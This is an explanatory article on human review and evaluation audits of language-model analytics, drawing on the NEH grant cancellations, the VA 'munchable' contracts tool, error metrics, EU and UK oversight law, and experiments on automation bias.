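# Human Oversight and Evaluation Audits of Language-Model Analytics in Use

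## What is language-model analytics, and how does it go wrong?

Language-model analytics is the use of a language model to classify, summarise, extract from, query or report on data, where people act on the result. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. With suitable instructions, those words can be a label, a summary or a line of computer code. The appeal is speed. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that the British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some of which draw more than 100,000 responses. The government now has tools that sort the answers. The Home Office uses a model to summarise asylum interviews, and US officials used one to pick out veterans' contracts for cancellation.

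Organisations usually offer two safeguards. Human oversight lets people understand, check, correct, override or stop a system's outputs. An evaluation audit is a planned measurement of a system's errors on a defined set of outputs, against a stated standard. How much either one helps depends on the kind of mistake and the step where it happened.

### One grant, from description to decision

In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds work in history, literature and philosophy. The lawsuit had made the spreadsheets, prompts and emails public, so McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, could trace the whole pipeline. One of the grants that went through the pipeline was for "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how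 the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980.

The source data was a spreadsheet with a short description of each grant. The two men running the review, from the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), never opened the full applications. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT each description with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no and a reason in under 120 characters, and did not define DEI. The output for the plastics project was a "Yes", a sentence about the industry's influence on city officials, and the tag "#DEI".

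In the aggregation step, Fox merged the answers with earlier ratings by NEH staff and produced lists that marked each grant yes or no beside its "DEI rationale". These lists served as the report and went to the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the rationales. McDonald objected that some of them showed no DEI component, but DOGE overruled him. The decision took the form of termination letters in the first days of April 2025. About 1,477 grants were on the "to cancel" lists, and about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept.

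It is hard to say which step failed. The phrase "relate at all to" set a low bar for a "yes", the category had no definition, and the description left out most of the project. The yes/no column then hid how weak the reason was, so the label looked like every other label on the list. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that the same process marked an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI. These are striking examples chosen by a judge, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The court struck down the cancellations for viewpoint discrimination, unequal treatment and DOGE's lack of authority, and would not let the government shift the blame to ChatGPT.

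### What organisations ask models to do

The NEH case was classification, which means choosing a label from a fixed list. There are five other common tasks:

- Extraction pulls specified facts out of text. In *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026), models collected curing temperatures and humidity levels from papers on concrete.
- Finding themes means drawing up the list of labels in the first place, for instance by reading every answer to a consultation question and proposing the dozen points that people keep making.
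- Summarising condenses a document. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, give the example of a hospital stay boiled down for a discharge note.
- Querying a database in plain language: a manager types "refunds by region last quarter", and the model writes the query in SQL, the language that most databases run on.
- Drafting reports turns results into prose, such as a paragraph for executives on why sales fell.

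Real systems chain these tasks together. *From Models to Metrics* (2026), a governance paper that draws on 45 conversations with practitioners, describes a single workflow in which a model cleans the data, drafts the queries and narrates the results. Errors can accumulate across such steps. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) points out that if the model misses a theme when drawing up the list, it cannot later assign that theme to any response.

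### Kinds of error

Fabrication means that the output contains something the source does not support. *From Models to Metrics* lists fabricated evidence and "invented drivers", which are made-up causes for a change in the figures. For example, a sales report might attribute a drop in sales to a competitor's price cut when the data contains nothing about competitors. A reader who looks for the source of the claim can at least discover that there is none.

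Omissions are harder to spot because the output contains nothing to look up, so the checker has to read the original. When reviewers checked the output of the government tool Consult, they added 19,047 theme labels and removed only 6,498. Incubator for AI, which built the tool, thinks this is because people include themes more readily than Consult does. It could equally mean that Consult misses themes, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

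Misclassification is a wrong label, like the one on the plastics grant. It can also be hidden in code. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had models write scripts to prepare data from a long-running survey. The weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, produced what the paper calls "silent errors", where the scripts ran without warnings and the columns looked fine. One recoding bug changed the estimated link between having paid work at 19 and income at 32 from −£38.64 to +£10.60, reversing the finding. Data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the right coefficients, so the problem lies more with particular models and scripts than with the method.

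Sometimes the model never receives the right text. Every model has a limit on how much it can take in at once, and software that feeds it a long file may drop the end. Converting a file to text can also introduce errors. In either case, the model can still produce a well-formed record. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) extracted data from 536 papers in PDF form and got a valid record for each, but warns that some wrong entries may come from converting the PDFs to text.

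Answers can also change between runs. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. A setting called temperature controls how the software chooses between them. At zero it always takes the likelier word, and at 1.0 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about four runs in ten produce "no". *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran 100 texts from each of 14 studies through seven open models, ten times each at temperature 1.0, and counted a text as unstable if its label changed even once. Harder studies generally produced more unstable labels, and Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 were much more stable than LLaMA 3.1-8B.

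Temperature zero removes most of this, though not quite all. Cloud services spread requests over different machines, which add up long sums in different orders and round them differently, and one changed word early in a long answer can alter everything after it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives this explanation for why it ran its best set-ups five times. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such variation barely touches words with a probability near 0 or 1 and matters between about 0.2 and 0.8, in other words where the model was unsure anyway. For simple labelling it may be negligible: in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025), scores over five runs at temperature zero had a standard deviation of at most 0.008. (A steady score is slightly weaker evidence than it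 looks, since two labels can flip in opposite directions and leave the score where it was.)

A supplier can also replace the model itself. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that cloud models may change without notice and that old versions may disappear, making it impossible to rerun the original analysis.

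### Wrong cases and wrong totals

Each wrong label does harm if it decides whether someone gets a grant, even when the overall percentage is right. The mistakes may cancel out, though, if the labels are only used to calculate a percentage. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) gives an example of mistakes cancelling out. In a set of 500 tweets, 43.0% were hate speech according to the reference labels (the human judgements that an audit treats as correct). A model called Zephyr also reported 43.0%, but it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, which works out at 68 misses and 68 false alarms.

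A little algebra shows how lucky that was. Write *p* for the true share, *m* for the share of true cases that the model misses, and *f* for the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. Then:

reported share = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

This equals *p* only when *pm* = (1 − *p*)*f*. For Zephyr, both sides equal 0.136. If only 10% of the tweets were hateful, the same model with the same error rates would label 28% as hateful. Rare labels are especially prone to this error because even a low false-alarm rate applies to a very large number of harmless cases.

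On tweets about abortion, all three models underestimated opposition. The reference labels put it at 67.5%, compared with 27.9% for Zephyr and 43.9% for each of the other two models, with much of the difference going into the neutral category. All three have 7 billion parameters and are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. With any model, though, random errors that are as likely to push a total up as down tend to average out over more documents, while a consistent error in one direction stays the same size.

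Errors can also lean differently in different groups, and then a comparison between the groups can still be misleading even if the model is highly accurate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes this point about a model that is right 95% of the time. Say two regions send in equal numbers of letters, and 20% of the letters from each are complaints. The model labels every letter from the north correctly but misses half the complaints from the south. It is 95% accurate overall, yet its labels show half as many complaints from the south as from the north.

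Errors do not always do this kind of damage. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) traced uses of the verb "consider" over two centuries and found the model's mistakes scattered from the 1820s to the 2010s; correcting them all would not have changed the ranking of the variants. Reviewers of Consult changed the labels on 27% of responses, but the more common themes moved only half a place in the rankings on average. But *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) replicated 37 labelling tasks from social science and found that labelling errors led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31–50% of cases.

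### What a reviewer can catch and what an audit can catch

Output review is a person's check of an individual output before or after it is used. Anyone who had compared the plastics description with ChatGPT's answer could have seen that the reason did not support the label and, if they had the authority, could have removed the label before a letter went out. Output review can catch fabrications and bad labels before they harm the person concerned, and it can catch omissions too if the reviewer reads the source.

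A reviewer cannot see a rate or a pattern from single cases. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model for three kinds of summary. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each kind, but never often enough to worry anyone. Only when somebody pools the reports from all three do they see that the gaps appear when the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital can then fix the problem by adding a step that shortens the input. The case is hypothetical but plausible, because each reviewer did the job properly without having the information needed to find the pattern.

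An audit supplies that information by scoring a defined set of outputs against one standard, which can show how often the model errs, in which direction and for whom. Before launch, an audit can stop a bad system from going live. Afterwards, it can show that something has gone wrong, but it does not correct errors outside the set that the auditors checked. For example, knowing that Zephyr misses 31.6% of hateful tweets does not identify which ones. An audit is also only as good as its standard. One that compared only totals would have given Zephyr a perfect score. An audit of ChatGPT's DEI labels would first have needed a definition of DEI, which Fox never wrote.

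### Scoring the agreement

Suppose a model assigns themes A and B to a consultation response, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, here 2 out of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the correct labels that the model found, 2 out of 3, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.8

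The harmonic mean of precision and recall sits closer to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by labelling everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by labelling only the obvious cases. This example comes from Incubator for AI, which calculates F1 for each response and then averages the scores so that long responses with many themes do not dominate. It also concedes that the reviewer's answer is not inherently "correct", but calculating F1 requires treating one set of labels as if it were.

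Cohen's kappa treats the two sides as equals. It measures agreement between two labellers after subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Take 100 yes/no labels:

| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 5 | 4 |
| Rater 1: no | 4 | 87 |

The raters agree on 92 of the 100, so raw agreement is 0.92. But each says "no" 91% of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree often. They would both say yes with probability 0.09 × 0.09 and both say no with probability 0.91 × 0.91, which adds up to 0.836. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could be:

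kappa = (0.92 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.51

If the same 92 agreements had been split evenly, 46 yes and 46 no, with the 8 disagreements still divided equally, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84. The Department for Transport says this sensitivity to rare labels is a known limitation, and adds that kappa assumes raters guess when unsure, which professionals seldom do. It therefore reports raw agreement as well. Still, the low kappa in the table reflects real disagreement about the yes labels, since one rater said yes to nine and the other agreed on only five of them.

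## What does human oversight of model outputs involve?

Human oversight covers very different jobs. A person can approve each output, monitor the system and step in on exceptions, or review how it performs overall. The European Commission's expert group on AI made this division in 2019, and much later writing has kept roughly the same one. A caseworker who reads a summary before signing a letter is doing the first kind of oversight, while a director who looks at error figures twice a year and decides whether to keep the software is doing the third.

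### Where the overseer stands

When a person must approve each output before it takes effect, they have a chance to catch every error before it does harm. This is what "human in the loop" usually means, and the Home Office uses the phrase for its asylum summaries. But checking every output takes a lot of time. A consultation with 100,000 responses, at two minutes each, needs about 3,300 hours of checking, or roughly two years of one person's work. Organisations buy these tools to save that time, so there is always pressure to shorten the check. Checking outputs one at a time also leaves patterns across cases hidden, as in the hospital example.

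In monitoring, or "human on the loop", the system goes ahead unless something prompts a person to intervene. The prompt might be a low confidence score, an empty field, an odd value or a complaint. For example, a council might use a model to sort 10,000 letters a month and send staff the 500 that the model marks as uncertain. If the model mislabels 400 letters and 150 of those are among the 500 sent to staff, then 250 wrong labels go through even if the staff make no mistakes. Monitoring therefore depends on its triggers, and it is poor at catching omissions and confident mistakes. Complaints help only if the people affected know that something went wrong.

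Someone who reviews a tool's overall performance (the expert group called this "human in command") looks at error rates, complaints and audit results, and can rewrite the instructions, narrow the tool's use or switch it off. This person can see that the tool is failing for one region or one type of document, and can question whether it should be used at all. But the figures become available only after the harm has happened, and acting on them doesn't help people whose cases are already closed. An evaluation audit can supply the figures, but someone with authority over the tool has to act on them.

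An organisation can use all three arrangements at once, and probably should for decisions about individuals. Still, the phrase "human in the loop" only describes where a person is placed in the process.

### What the overseer needs

To find a mistake and act on it, a reviewer needs competence, time, authority, access to the source and a record of what they changed.

Reviewers need to check the output against the complete source, because a summary that leaves out a threat to an asylum applicant's brother reads just as smoothly as one that includes it. Software can prevent this check without anyone noticing, for instance by showing reviewers the same shortened text that it sent to the model. The output can then match the text they see even if it omits important details from the full source. Justin Fox had this problem with the humanities grants, because he and ChatGPT both saw only the short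 descriptions.

Reviewers need to know both the subject and the software, and one person rarely knows both. For example, it may take someone who knows hospitals to realise that a contract for lifting equipment matters to patients, and someone who knows the software to realise that it read only the opening pages.

Time is the easiest condition to check, because it only requires comparing how long a review takes with how long the reviewer has. If a contract takes half an hour to read and a reviewer has two minutes, the reviewer can only judge whether the output looks reasonable. This is a weak check, because language models are very good at producing plausible output.

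A reviewer who finds an error but has no authority to correct it can't change the outcome, as McDonald learned at the humanities agency. Even reviewers with the formal power to override the model will probably agree with it more often than they should if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification and an awkward conversation with a manager. The default also determines what happens to cases that nobody had time to review.

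The record should show who reviewed the output, what they read, what they changed and why, so that others can later tell whether the review was careful. Even a good record needs an accompanying audit. Suppose reviewers changed 1% of outputs. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewers may be excellent. If an audit of the unreviewed outputs finds errors in 10%, the reviewers missed at least nine errors in ten.

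### The veterans' contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, started there on 17 March and wrote a tool the next day to find contracts the department could do without. He had no experience of government or health care. ProPublica (2025), a news organisation that obtained the code from a source, reported that the tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE".

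The software ran an OpenAI model in two passes, one to extract the contract number, total value and other details, and one to decide whether the contract was "munchable". Both times it gave the model only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words. ProPublica notes in its line-by-line analysis of the prompts that OpenAI had models that could take in more than 50 times as much. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract.

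According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), the model was instructed to sort contracts by their distance from the patient. Bedside nurses were "direct patient care" and safe from cuts, while contracts "multiple layers removed" from care, such as those for the internet connection at VA offices, were candidates for cutting. The model also had to identify services that staff could take over. It had almost no information about the staff, and it flagged more than 500 contracts on that ground.

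The model also gave a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were available in public databases. For another contract, the model filled in every field as "not found" but still labeled the contract "munchable", treating it as administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves.

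"I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," Lavingia told ProPublica. He says that nobody did, that he gave the list to VA employees, and that no contract was ended without human review. Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, went further in a statement reported by ProPublica, describing "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by career experts responsible for the contracts, senior leaders and contracting officials.

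Some of the evidence supports them. By mid-2025 the department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655. Even if all of those came from the munchable list, more than 1,300 flagged contracts had not been cancelled by then. ProPublica could confirm only about two dozen cancellations from the list. Lavingia also says that VA staff corrected the wrong values, which would mean someone had checked them. So the department did not simply cancel every contract the model flagged. But the remaining contracts don't prove careful review, since some decisions may still have been pending.

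The most quoted evidence against the department dates from before Lavingia's AI analysis, when DOGE was picking contracts by other means. One employee recalled having just a few hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to one sentence of at most 255 characters. Both show how the department handled an earlier set of proposed cancellations, so they are weaker evidence about the munchable list, which it may have handled better.

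The earlier practice may still matter, though, because of how the email set the default.

The email told staff that a contract was on a list for termination and that, if this was "not acceptable", they should take a justification up their chain of command. The contract would therefore be cancelled if no one objected. Nothing in the reporting shows that the department had reversed this default by the time the munchable list arrived.

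Many people inside the department told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Lawmakers had the same difficulty. At a forum in June 2025, two senators and a representative said that the department's lists of cancelled contracts were incomplete and full of errors. If a multilevel review took place, it should have left a record of names, dates and reasons that the department could have released to answer its critics.

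At the half-hour per contract used above, reading the 2,000 flagged contracts would take 1,000 hours, or about six people working for a month, which suggests that a proper review was feasible. Reading all 76,000 would take more than 200 people for the same month. Using a crude filter to choose which contracts to read carefully is sensible, provided that someone does read them carefully.

Other kinds of oversight would have caught some errors with less work. A rule that held back any contract with missing fields would have kept the ceiling lifts off the list. Anyone who sorted the spreadsheet by value would have seen $34 million about 1,100 times in a row, but the figure would have looked plausible to someone reviewing a single contract. People did look at the tool's overall performance, but apparently they were looking for only one kind of error. ProPublica found that every clarification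 added to the prompt in response to past mistakes addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thinks a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

The claim of human review is therefore credible in the narrow sense that people were involved between the list and the cancellations. It remains unproven that they had the full contract, enough time and the power to say no. The burden of proof lies with the department, which holds the records.

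### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for certain uses in eight areas, among them employment, public benefits, policing and asylum. Companies that supply such systems are "providers" and organisations that use them are "deployers".

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out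 of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These requirements cover two of the five conditions above by name, and "support" could include time. Neither article expressly gives the overseer a right to the full source document, and an automatic log of what the software did may contain little about what the reviewer read.

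None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices
- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before the rules began, unless a significant design change brings them in sooner

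The main official reason is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The same amending law weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

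The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from the high-risk rules, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. There is an exemption for preparatory work, which under the draft depends on what the output contributes. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders may qualify. Software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not count as performing a narrow procedural task, and software that recommends an outcome in a particular case is not merely preparatory. Software that summarizes an asylum interview is harder to classify, because it recommends nothing but selects which facts about the applicant the official will see first.

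Even when the duty applies, compliance will be hard to prove. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. For example, it is easier for an inspector to confirm that a stop button exists than that a tired official would press it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

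Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction doesn't apply if a human is involved in the decision, so organisations have a reason to add a token reviewer. European regulators anticipated this, and their 2018 guidance says that the involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

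In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score could itself be the automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a model's label could be the automated decision even though an official signs the letter.

Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than the old rule did, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision must be able to learn about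 it, respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

All these laws leave gaps for language-model analytics. Sorting consultation responses doesn't obviously belong to any of the AI Act's eight areas. The data protection rules protect individuals, and the decisions in the veterans' contracts review concerned contracts with suppliers, so a European ministry that copied the review would probably fall outside those rules too. The patients who needed the ceiling lifts would have been affected only indirectly.

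### Can the requirement do harm?

Ben Green, a researcher who studies algorithms in government, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. People defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is. In Green's view, the policies therefore provide little protection, and they let an agency adopt a tool that nobody would accept on its own merits, point to the human reviewer as the safeguard, and blame that reviewer when something goes wrong.

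The veterans' case fits the second step. Experts told ProPublica that a general-purpose model, shown a few pages and with little information about the department, was the wrong tool. The official reply was about the people who received the list afterwards and did not address whether the list was good enough to give them. A specialist interviewed in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* likewise describes people treating oversight as a "panacea" and no longer worrying about the AI.

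Green proposes moving the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the case. For the munchable tool, the evidence might have come from a trial in which contracting staff judged a few hundred contracts with and without the model's labels, but the 30-day deadline left no time for one.

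Johann Laux is more hopeful in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but points out that the same is true of politicians and officials. Democracies design their institutions on the assumption that people will fail, so they require officials to give reasons, share decisions and submit to outside scrutiny. In output review, this could mean that a second person rechecks a random share of approvals, that reviewers don't report to the manager whose savings target depends on the tool, and that a case stays unchanged until someone has reviewed it.

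Green and Laux both distrust reliance on a lone reviewer and look to institutions instead. Green would keep a tool out of use until the agency shows that its oversight works, while Laux concentrates on improving fallible oversight. Green's position is stronger for tools like DOGE's "munchable" one, because good institutional design depends on an organisation that wants to find its errors, and DOGE's revisions to the prompt targeted only one kind of error. Laux's approach looks reasonable for a consultation tool whose builders publish their reviewers' corrections, and waiting for conclusive evidence in that case could do more harm than good.

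Green's first step also depends on what the reviewer is checking. Much of the research behind it concerns risk scores, such as the predicted chance that a defendant will reoffend, which a judge cannot check against a known answer. A reviewer can often check a theme label or a summary by reading the source text. People may therefore do better with language-model outputs than the older studies imply, although they may not bother to read the source.

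## How reliably do people catch a model's mistakes?

Reviewers can approve a wrong output even when they have the source, the time and the authority to correct it. In recent experiments, researchers gave professionals AI outputs that contained known errors and counted how many they caught. The reviewers caught only some of the errors, and fewer than half in two of the studies. They also rejected many correct answers, which in one study did more harm than accepting wrong ones.

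### Automation bias

In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example when an official cancels a useful contract because a model labelled it "munchable". They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, for example when a caseworker overlooks a threat to an asylum applicant because a model's summary left it out.

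Missed mistakes are usually explained by how people divide limited attention. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reached this conclusion about both over-reliance and the failure to check in a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). For example, a reviewer who has 300 theme labels to check and finds the first 50 correct may reasonably start to read the responses a little faster. By the two-hundredth, the reviewer may be looking at the response without taking it in, and will approve a wrong label as easily as a right one. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* adds that people tend to choose whatever takes the least mental effort, and that a heavy workload makes the problem worse.

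A language model's mistakes may be especially hard to catch because they come in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

### Hits, false alarms and rare errors

A reviewer who flags everything will catch every error and be useless. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, deals with this by separating how well someone tells wrong outputs from right ones from how readily they object. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Two further measures come from these:

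sensitivity: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a rate into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. A *d′* of zero means the reviewer flags right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A high *c* means the reviewer needs strong evidence of an error before flagging an output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same measures to models that act as overseers.

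A reviewer who flags 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones has a *d′* of about 1.8 and a *c* of about 0.4, since z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.1) is −1.28. If the reviewer checks 1,000 outputs and 100 are wrong, they flag 70 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 30 errors among the 840 outputs that pass, so the error rate falls from 10% to 3.6%.

Now suppose the organisation buys a better model and only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. The same reviewer flags 7 of those and 99 correct ones, so only 7 of the 106 flags are justified. If a colleague needs ten minutes to check each flag, finding one real error takes about two and a half hours, up from 23 minutes with the old model.

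After enough false alarms, most people would probably require stronger evidence before objecting. A reviewer who cuts their false-alarm rate to 1%, with *d′* still at 1.8, has a hit rate of only about 30%, because z(*H*) is now 1.81 − 2.33 = −0.52. The reviewer can still distinguish correct answers from errors as well as before, but now misses about 70% of the errors.

| | Errors caught | False alarms | Justified flags | Errors left |
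|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong, original reviewer | 70 | 90 | 44% | 30 of 840 |
| 10 wrong, original reviewer | 7 | 99 | 7% | 3 of 894 |
| 10 wrong, more reluctant reviewer | 3 | 10 | 23% | 7 of 987 |

Review can therefore get harder as models improve, even though fewer mistakes get through (seven rather than 30). Most of that reduction came from the better model, and the reviewer removed only three errors. An organisation that presents human review as its main safeguard would be overstating how much the review contributes.

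The calculation assumes that sensitivity stays the same, but sensitivity may change. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites well-documented findings that people detect fewer signals when signals are rarer and the longer they watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* says that in aviation, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

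These findings come largely from people watching displays and controls, where a signal may be gone in seconds. Someone reviewing a summary can reread it, so the drop may be smaller. The findings are still a reason for caution about the experiments below, because several used planted errors that were far more frequent than a good model's. Participants who see an error in every second case have more reason to stay alert than a reviewer who sees one a week.

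### Experiments with wrong answers

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that predates the use of language models in clinics. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Expertise helped, but very experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

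A similar test with a language model had milder results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. They also put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

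The scores are averages over six cases, only three of them flawed, so the loss on those three may have been about twice as large. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than with none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, before and after seeing advice from a system called CORA. After each initial answer, the doctors saw CORA's answer and the sources it cited, rated whether those sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with help.

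The paper's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Doctors had the right answer in 48 of those before they saw CORA's answer and in 31 afterwards, so wrong advice cost 17 correct answers. But there were also 171 decisions in which the doctor started out wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of them the doctor still finished with a wrong answer. Failing to accept good advice therefore cost more than three times as many correct answers as accepting bad advice. (The two may not be equally harmful to patients, of course.)

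Checking a grade is closer to output review than diagnosing a patient is. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria. They first worked alone, then saw scores and reasons from a model-based system and were told that "the assistant can be wrong". The researchers had shifted some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and analysed 26 of these planted errors. Experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1, well below the imaginary reviewer's 1.8. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

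Most of the missed errors did little damage because experts rarely changed their own ratings, whatever the system showed. They revised 21% of ratings where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right. Sometimes they should have followed the system, as when it detected that the narrator of a video about cell division had placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the narrator's explanation. The experts also disagreed considerably with each other before they saw any scores, so the low catch rate may partly reflect subjective grading.

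*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did realistic work. This is a fair objection to much of the older research, but it does not explain the results for the radiologists, who were reading mammograms, or the doctors in Pakistan.

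Pathologists fit the survey's pattern better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how they used AI advice on tissue samples, although the AI was not a language model. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Even so, good advice led them to correct only 29 wrong judgements, so the advice did slightly more harm than good on this measure.

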